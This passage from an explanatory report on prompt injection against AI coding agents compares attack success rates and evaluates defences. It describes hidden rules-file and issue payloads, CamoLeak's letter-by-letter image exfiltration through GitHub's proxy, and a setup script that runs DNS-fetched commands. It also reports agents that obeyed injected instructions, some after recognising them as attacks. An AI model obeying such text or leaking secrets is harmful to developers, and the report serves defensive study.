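| Test | Where the payload was | Agent or model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack | Rules file | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 versions | 41–84% |
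| Wang and colleagues | Rules file | Cursor | 69–98% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules file | Claude Code | 31–59% |
| Forever | Rules file in Downloads | Codex | Over 90% |
| Forever | Rules file in Downloads | Claude Code | About 50% |
| Census replay | Issues and pull requests | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% |
| Census replay | Issues and pull requests | Four other models | 0% |
| IssueTrojanBench | Issues | Coding agents | 79% |

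### Why the rates differ so much

The best-tested explanation for the gap is the wording of the payload. Liu and colleagues tested 20 of their payloads, and 15 worked in their original form. None worked when they removed the heading that made the action compulsory and kept only the debugging excuse. Changing the developer's request made little difference, and 15 to 19 of the 20 worked. Wang and colleagues' increase from 15% to 79% is a similar result. Forever also found that Codex refused a short request to install the package but followed the attacker's long, dull file. The attackers in the census probably had less opportunity to refine their wording than a research team with its own test agents, which may account for much of the gap.

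The success rate also depends on the software around the model. In AIShellJack's tests on the same project, Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69% of the payloads in Cursor and 52% in Copilot. Wang and colleagues ran one model in several open-source agents and found large differences but no consistent ranking. Aider was far more vulnerable than OpenCode to the lookalike of the NumPy package, while OpenCode was more vulnerable to the lookalike of pandas. A success rate measured for a model on its own may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for a product that uses it.

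None of these experiments gives the same agent the same payload in both a rules file and a stranger's issue, so none directly tests whether agents trust rules files more. It seems natural that they would, since a rules file exists to give the agent orders. The IssueTrojanBench result suggests that issues can be dangerous too. In that scenario, the developer asks the agent to fix the issue, which gives the agent a reason to follow what the issue says, whereas most of the agents in the census replay only had to sort or review an item.

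Newer models may be better at resisting hidden instructions. AIShellJack's figures come from mid-2025 products, and the replay used models more than a year newer. But none of these studies ran AIShellJack's payloads on the newer models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model age from the other differences between the tests.

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models are harder to hijack. The smallest model did worst in the replay, but Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to steer when the agent software stayed the same. They attribute this to stronger models following rules more faithfully. Both results could be right. Many of the attacks in the replay asked for something blatant, such as revealing secrets, which a stronger model is more likely to recognise as hostile. A rule about which package to import, by contrast, resembles the ordinary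 rules that a good coding agent should follow. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require giving both kinds of payload to the same models.

A longer test can raise or lower the measured success rate. Nakibly and Babo judged each model on a single response, so they would have missed an agent that first read a few files and ran the injected command later. A full session can also give an agent time to recover. Wang and colleagues traced 87 runs in which Claude Code faced the NumPy attack. The attack succeeded in 27. In another 33, the agent imported the lookalike package, found that it wasn't installed, and went back to the real one. If the researchers had stopped at the first import, they would have reported a success rate of 69% instead of 31%. In three of the successful runs, the agent identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway, apparently because it came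 from a rules file.

None of these studies ran the same attacks with both real and imitation tools, so they don't show whether agents behave differently with each. The rates from AIShellJack and from Wang and colleagues also apply only to agents that can act without asking. A developer who reads each command before approving it should stop some of these attacks, but can miss commands that the agent writes into a source file instead of running directly. When Liu and colleagues told Cursor to write the malicious commands into a source file, 88% of the attempts produced a file containing them. A developer who later ran the program normally would run those commands too.

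## What detection tools and other defences can do

Defences can act at four points to prevent or limit the damage from a hidden payload. A scanner checks files before an agent opens them, and a filter checks text on its way to the model. A monitor tracks what the agent does on the developer's machine, and permissions limit what it can do, regardless of what it has read. HiddenLayer sells a filter called AI Detection and Response (AIDR), and Legit Security sells a monitor called VibeGuard.

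| Where the defence acts | Examples | What it examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Pillar's rule scanner, GitHub's warning | Invisible characters | Payloads written in ordinary letters |
| The route to the model | AIDR | Text sent to the model | Code that runs without passing through the model |
| The developer's machine | VibeGuard | The agent's prompts, settings, tools and commands | Agents that run elsewhere, such as on a website |
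| The agent's permissions | Restricted tokens, sandboxes, approval prompts | Whether the agent may take an action | Harmful uses of permitted actions |

Much of the advice about these defences comes from companies that sell them. Pillar, HiddenLayer and Legit have each published a working attack and offered a tool against such attacks. Publishing the attack is not evidence that the tool stops it.

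### Scanning files for hidden characters

Pillar offers a free online scanner for rules files, and Karliner uses it to reveal the invisible text in the demonstration file. The warning GitHub added after Pillar's report similarly alerts people to invisible text in files they view on its website.

Software can easily find hidden characters by comparing each code point with a list, and an attacker who writes in tag characters can't avoid this check. Deciding why a character is there is harder, and GitHub leaves that to the reader.

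If a tool warns about every invisible character, almost all of its warnings will be false alarms. Nakibly and Babo had to decode the invisible Unicode in popular READMEs by hand to find the one instruction aimed at a visitor's agent. Most of the rest came from emoji, flags, Persian and Arabic spelling, or copying and pasting. Another 587 cases in newly created repositories contained no injection.

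A scanner could do better by treating tag characters and zero-width characters differently. Tag characters have little accepted use outside flag emoji, so a long run of them is suspicious, and deleting it would rarely harm a file. Deleting every zero-width character, however, would damage Persian text, which uses some of them.

Karliner also recommends reviewing rules files as carefully as executable code, and checking the agent's work for unexpected imports and links to outside resources. Checking the agent's work doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the rule.

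### Judging text on its way to the model

HiddenLayer's researchers installed AIDR on the connection they had used to read Cursor's context. In a video demonstration, a user set up a harmless repository without interruption, and AIDR protected the agent when the user tried one with a hidden payload.

This is a good place for a filter because the filter receives the same text as the model, so it doesn't matter how the attacker hid that text from people. But Schulz and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and the public evidence in their account is one demonstration by the seller.

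When Wang and colleagues ran existing prompt-injection detectors on their poisoned rules files, the detectors either missed most of the attacks or raised many false alarms. One likely reason is that these detectors look for text that gives instructions to a model, and a legitimate rules file consists of such instructions.

Agent skills present the same difficulty. *SkillGate* (2026), which introduces a detector of that name, tested several tools on 1,500 harmless skill files. ClawVet flagged 50.4% of them, SkillScanner 17.4% and SkillGate 1.13%. Adding a language model to SkillScanner cut its false alarms to 0.73%, but that version caught less than a quarter as many malicious files as SkillGate. SkillGate still missed 23% of the malicious files in this test, which its own developers ran.

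A scanner can also flag a malicious file for the wrong reason. A developer might then fix a harmless passage and leave the payload in place. *SkillSecurer* (2026) accounted for this in its comparison of scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent by using a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the evidence each scanner quoted concerned the planted injection.

### VibeGuard and CamoLeak

Legit Security (2025) launched VibeGuard on November 12, 2025. In its announcement, the company cited CamoLeak, an attack it had found in GitHub Copilot Chat, to show that prompt injection can easily manipulate agents. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists press coverage of CamoLeak dated October 8.

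According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, a researcher placed a hidden comment in the description of a pull request. When another user asked Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website, to explain the pull request, it followed the instructions in the comment. Copilot Chat had that user's permissions, so it could also read the user's private repositories.

Getting the data out was harder because GitHub's pages do not load images directly from outside websites. GitHub fetches them through a proxy called Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, and Copilot Chat could not sign a new address containing a stolen secret. The researcher therefore had GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol in advance, and put the whole set in the payload. Copilot Chat then spelled out the secret as a row of transparent images, and the researcher could read it from the order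 of the requests to their server. In the demonstration, this exposed the description of an unpatched flaw in a private project.

The vulnerability had a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. GitHub fixed it by August 14, 2025, by turning off images in Copilot Chat. This removed the attack's way of sending data out, but it would not by itself stop the model from following a hidden comment.

CamoLeak is good evidence of the problem but doesn't show that VibeGuard solves it, because the attack took place on GitHub's website and the first version of VibeGuard was a plugin for the developer's editor.

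Legit Security's *Introducing VibeGuard* describes a plugin connected to a central console. A company's security team can use the console to see which agents, models and MCP servers (add-ons that give an agent more tools or data) its developers use, and to block any it has not approved. The team can also stop agents from opening files that often contain passwords, and receive an alert when a developer switches an agent to a mode like Auto-Run. These controls could limit an attack even if VibeGuard does not detect the payload. For instance, a ban on opening SSH keys could have stopped HiddenLayer's second demonstration.

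VibeGuard also scans newly generated code for flaws and gives agents secure-coding instructions. These instructions act as an extra prompt, much like a rules file, so they presumably work only if the model follows Legit's text over the attacker's.

The claims about hidden text are less specific. Legit Security's *From Chatbot to Code Threat* calls VibeGuard a "firewall" between the user and the agent that stops prompt injection and identifies hidden prompts, but it doesn't explain how. *The Missing Security Layer in AI-First Development*, also from Legit Security, gives the example of a README with instructions for an agent to leak a file of secrets. The features it then describes check MCP servers, agent settings and generated code, but none clearly examines the README.

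Legit Security (2026) announced VibeGuard 2.0 on August 3, 2026. It runs across the developer's whole computer rather than as an editor extension, which users could easily remove. It finds installed agents, monitors the commands they run, and blocks commands that a policy classifies as dangerous. It also has protections against agents or attackers that try to disable it.

Watching commands is a sensible change because an attempt to send a key to a stranger is dangerous whatever text prompted it. But Cursor's denylist and allowlist repeatedly failed to recognise dangerous commands, and the announcement doesn't explain how VibeGuard avoids the same mistakes.

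No detection rate or independent test for VibeGuard appears to be public. In the product's datasheet, *When AI Writes the Code, Legit Secures It*, Legit Security promises to prevent prompt injection but gives no figures. The company has also publicised VibeGuard's listing as a "sample vendor" in a March 2026 report by the research firm Gartner, but its notice includes a disclaimer that Gartner endorses no company.

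*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) reports that an academic program of that name found 100% of the planted problems in eight synthetic projects. The program looks for packaging mistakes, such as private files left in published software, and does not detect prompt injection. It is unrelated to the other tool called VibeGuard.

### Why most alerts are false

The GitHub census shows how hard it is to recognise an attack from its text. Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false positives. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted payloads, and 12 were tests of detectors and similar tools.

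Language models also made many mistakes. Of the items that reached manual review, a model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. In 101 cases, the model had mistaken a project's messages to its own agents for an attack because they were phrased as commands. It also put 11 of the 43 real attacks in the wrong category.

A purpose-built detector might do better. The researchers told their first model to flag anything doubtful so that it wouldn't miss attacks, and the models didn't see the visible part of each item. But even a detector that interprets the text more accurately can't solve the whole problem, because whether an instruction is an attack can depend on who wrote it.

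The rarity of attacks makes false alarms worse. The census found about 4.9 million items with hidden text, including 43 attacks. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items. It would find about 43 attacks and raise about 4,900 false alarms:

share of alerts that are real = 43 ÷ (43 + 4,900) ≈ 0.9%

For half of its alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 115,000 harmless items. At the rates measured for SkillGate, the detector would find 33 attacks and raise about 55,000 false alarms. SkillGate was built for skill files, so these counts only illustrate the scale.

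These totals cover a large part of GitHub, so no one person would have to handle all the alerts. At the 0.1% rate, an agent that read 1,000 harmless items with hidden text would trigger about one false alarm. Even at that rate, a developer who has seen only false alarms may dismiss a real one. An alert would be more likely to be real in a project like Gemini CLI, which attackers target unusually often.

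### Stripping hidden text or filtering by author

Software can delete all hidden text before the model reads it, which avoids having to judge that text. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that GitHub filters hidden characters and HTML comments out of users' input to the Copilot agent that runs on its servers. None of the attacks in the census succeeded in the replay once the researchers had removed the comments.

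It also deletes legitimate text, including the messages that some projects use to coordinate their agents. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar problem in prompt-injection defences generally. A model can avoid obeying an injected instruction by treating it as data or by dropping the text. Both look secure in a test that only checks whether the model obeyed, but dropping the text loses content.

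Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that a project's agents receive hidden text from its own members and bots but not from outsiders. This would preserve about 97% of the coordination messages and would have removed about 30 of the 43 attacks. The other 13, including the eleven bait issues, came from the repository owner's account.

Those 13 show the main limit of author filtering, which protects a project's agents from outsiders but doesn't protect a visitor from the project itself. When a developer clones an attacker's repository, the filter would trust the README because it comes from the project's owner. Stripping hidden text is the better choice for an unfamiliar repository. The visitor would lose little, because READMEs rarely contain hidden text meant for agents. An agent that edits the README would still need the original, or it might delete comments that the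 project's other tools rely on.

Author filtering also has to identify insiders correctly. GitHub labels organisation members as contributors if their membership is private, so a strict filter could discard their messages too.

### A repository with nothing hidden in it

A demonstration published on June 25, 2026, worked without any hidden text. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository that 0DIN built to look like an ordinary deployment tool. The victim asked Claude Code to get it running.

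The agent installed the required packages and tried to use the tool, which stopped with an error because the user had to initialise it first. The error message included the command to do so, and the agent ran it. That command started a setup script, which looked up a text entry in DNS, the internet's address directory, and executed its contents, giving the attacker a remote terminal with all the developer's privileges. The developer saw only two routine lines about setting up the environment.

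A hidden-text scanner would find nothing in this repository, and stripping comments would have no effect. A filter like AIDR would be checking setup notes and an error message much like those in many legitimate projects. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists error messages as one way to inject instructions into an agent, but an agent that ignored them would be bad at fixing software.

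A code scanner could catch the attack by flagging any script that executes text from a DNS lookup, although Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner ever would. The final command is outside the repository, but the script that fetches and runs it is inside, in plain view, so a careful reader could notice it too. The attacker could presumably fetch the command in some other way, so a rule against this one technique would offer limited protection.

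0DIN recommends that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. This would help, but it is hard to do reliably because the attacker can change the DNS entry at any time, even after the agent has displayed it. 0DIN's simpler advice is to treat setup scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code. It also sells a scanner, although this demonstration is mostly an argument against relying on scanning.

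### Limiting what the agent can do

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. An agent that labels issues, for example, only needs to read them and add labels. Nakibly and Babo advise against giving it a command line it doesn't need or a token that can change code, and against keeping secrets in any automated job that an outsider can trigger. The 19 attacks that tried to steal secrets would have obtained little from an agent restricted in this way.

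Least privilege cannot prevent misuse of the access an agent still has. In four of the eight successful replays, the attacker only wanted the agent to apply the wrong labels, which a labelling agent is normally allowed to do. Nakibly and Babo therefore add that an agent's verdict should never be enough on its own to pass a security check.

According to Microsoft's documentation, only people with write access to a project can give GitHub's cloud agent work, and the agent can't push changes directly to the main version of the code. The person who requested a change can't approve it. In its bug bounty rules, GitHub asks researchers to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository or that its changes bypassed the required review. An injection that only makes the agent propose bad code meets neither condition, so a human reviewer still has to notice the problem.

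An agent on a developer's own machine is harder to restrict because its job includes installing packages and running commands. A sandbox can limit the damage, but only if it has no gaps like the one Straiker found in Cursor's. The agent also usually needs some internet access, and CamoLeak sent data out through GitHub's own image proxy, which a firewall would probably allow. Keeping keys out of the sandbox is safer than trying to block every route for sending data out, though some projects won't run without the keys.

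Approval prompts leave the decision to the developer. They don't help if the agent can do harm without triggering one, as in HiddenLayer's attack, which used tools that need no approval. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes now-fixed flaws in the Copilot Chat extension that could have let an attacker steal GitHub tokens or run code without confirmation.

Developers who tire of approval prompts can turn on a mode in which software approves the agent's actions for them. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack on two of these modes, Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review". The attackers spread instructions through the source code of a software library, and the agent encountered them while checking the library for security problems.

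A developer who reads every approval prompt can still approve an attack. In 0DIN's demonstration, a prompt for the initialisation command would have shown only an ordinary setup step from the project's instructions. The developer would have had to open the script before agreeing to run it to discover the danger.
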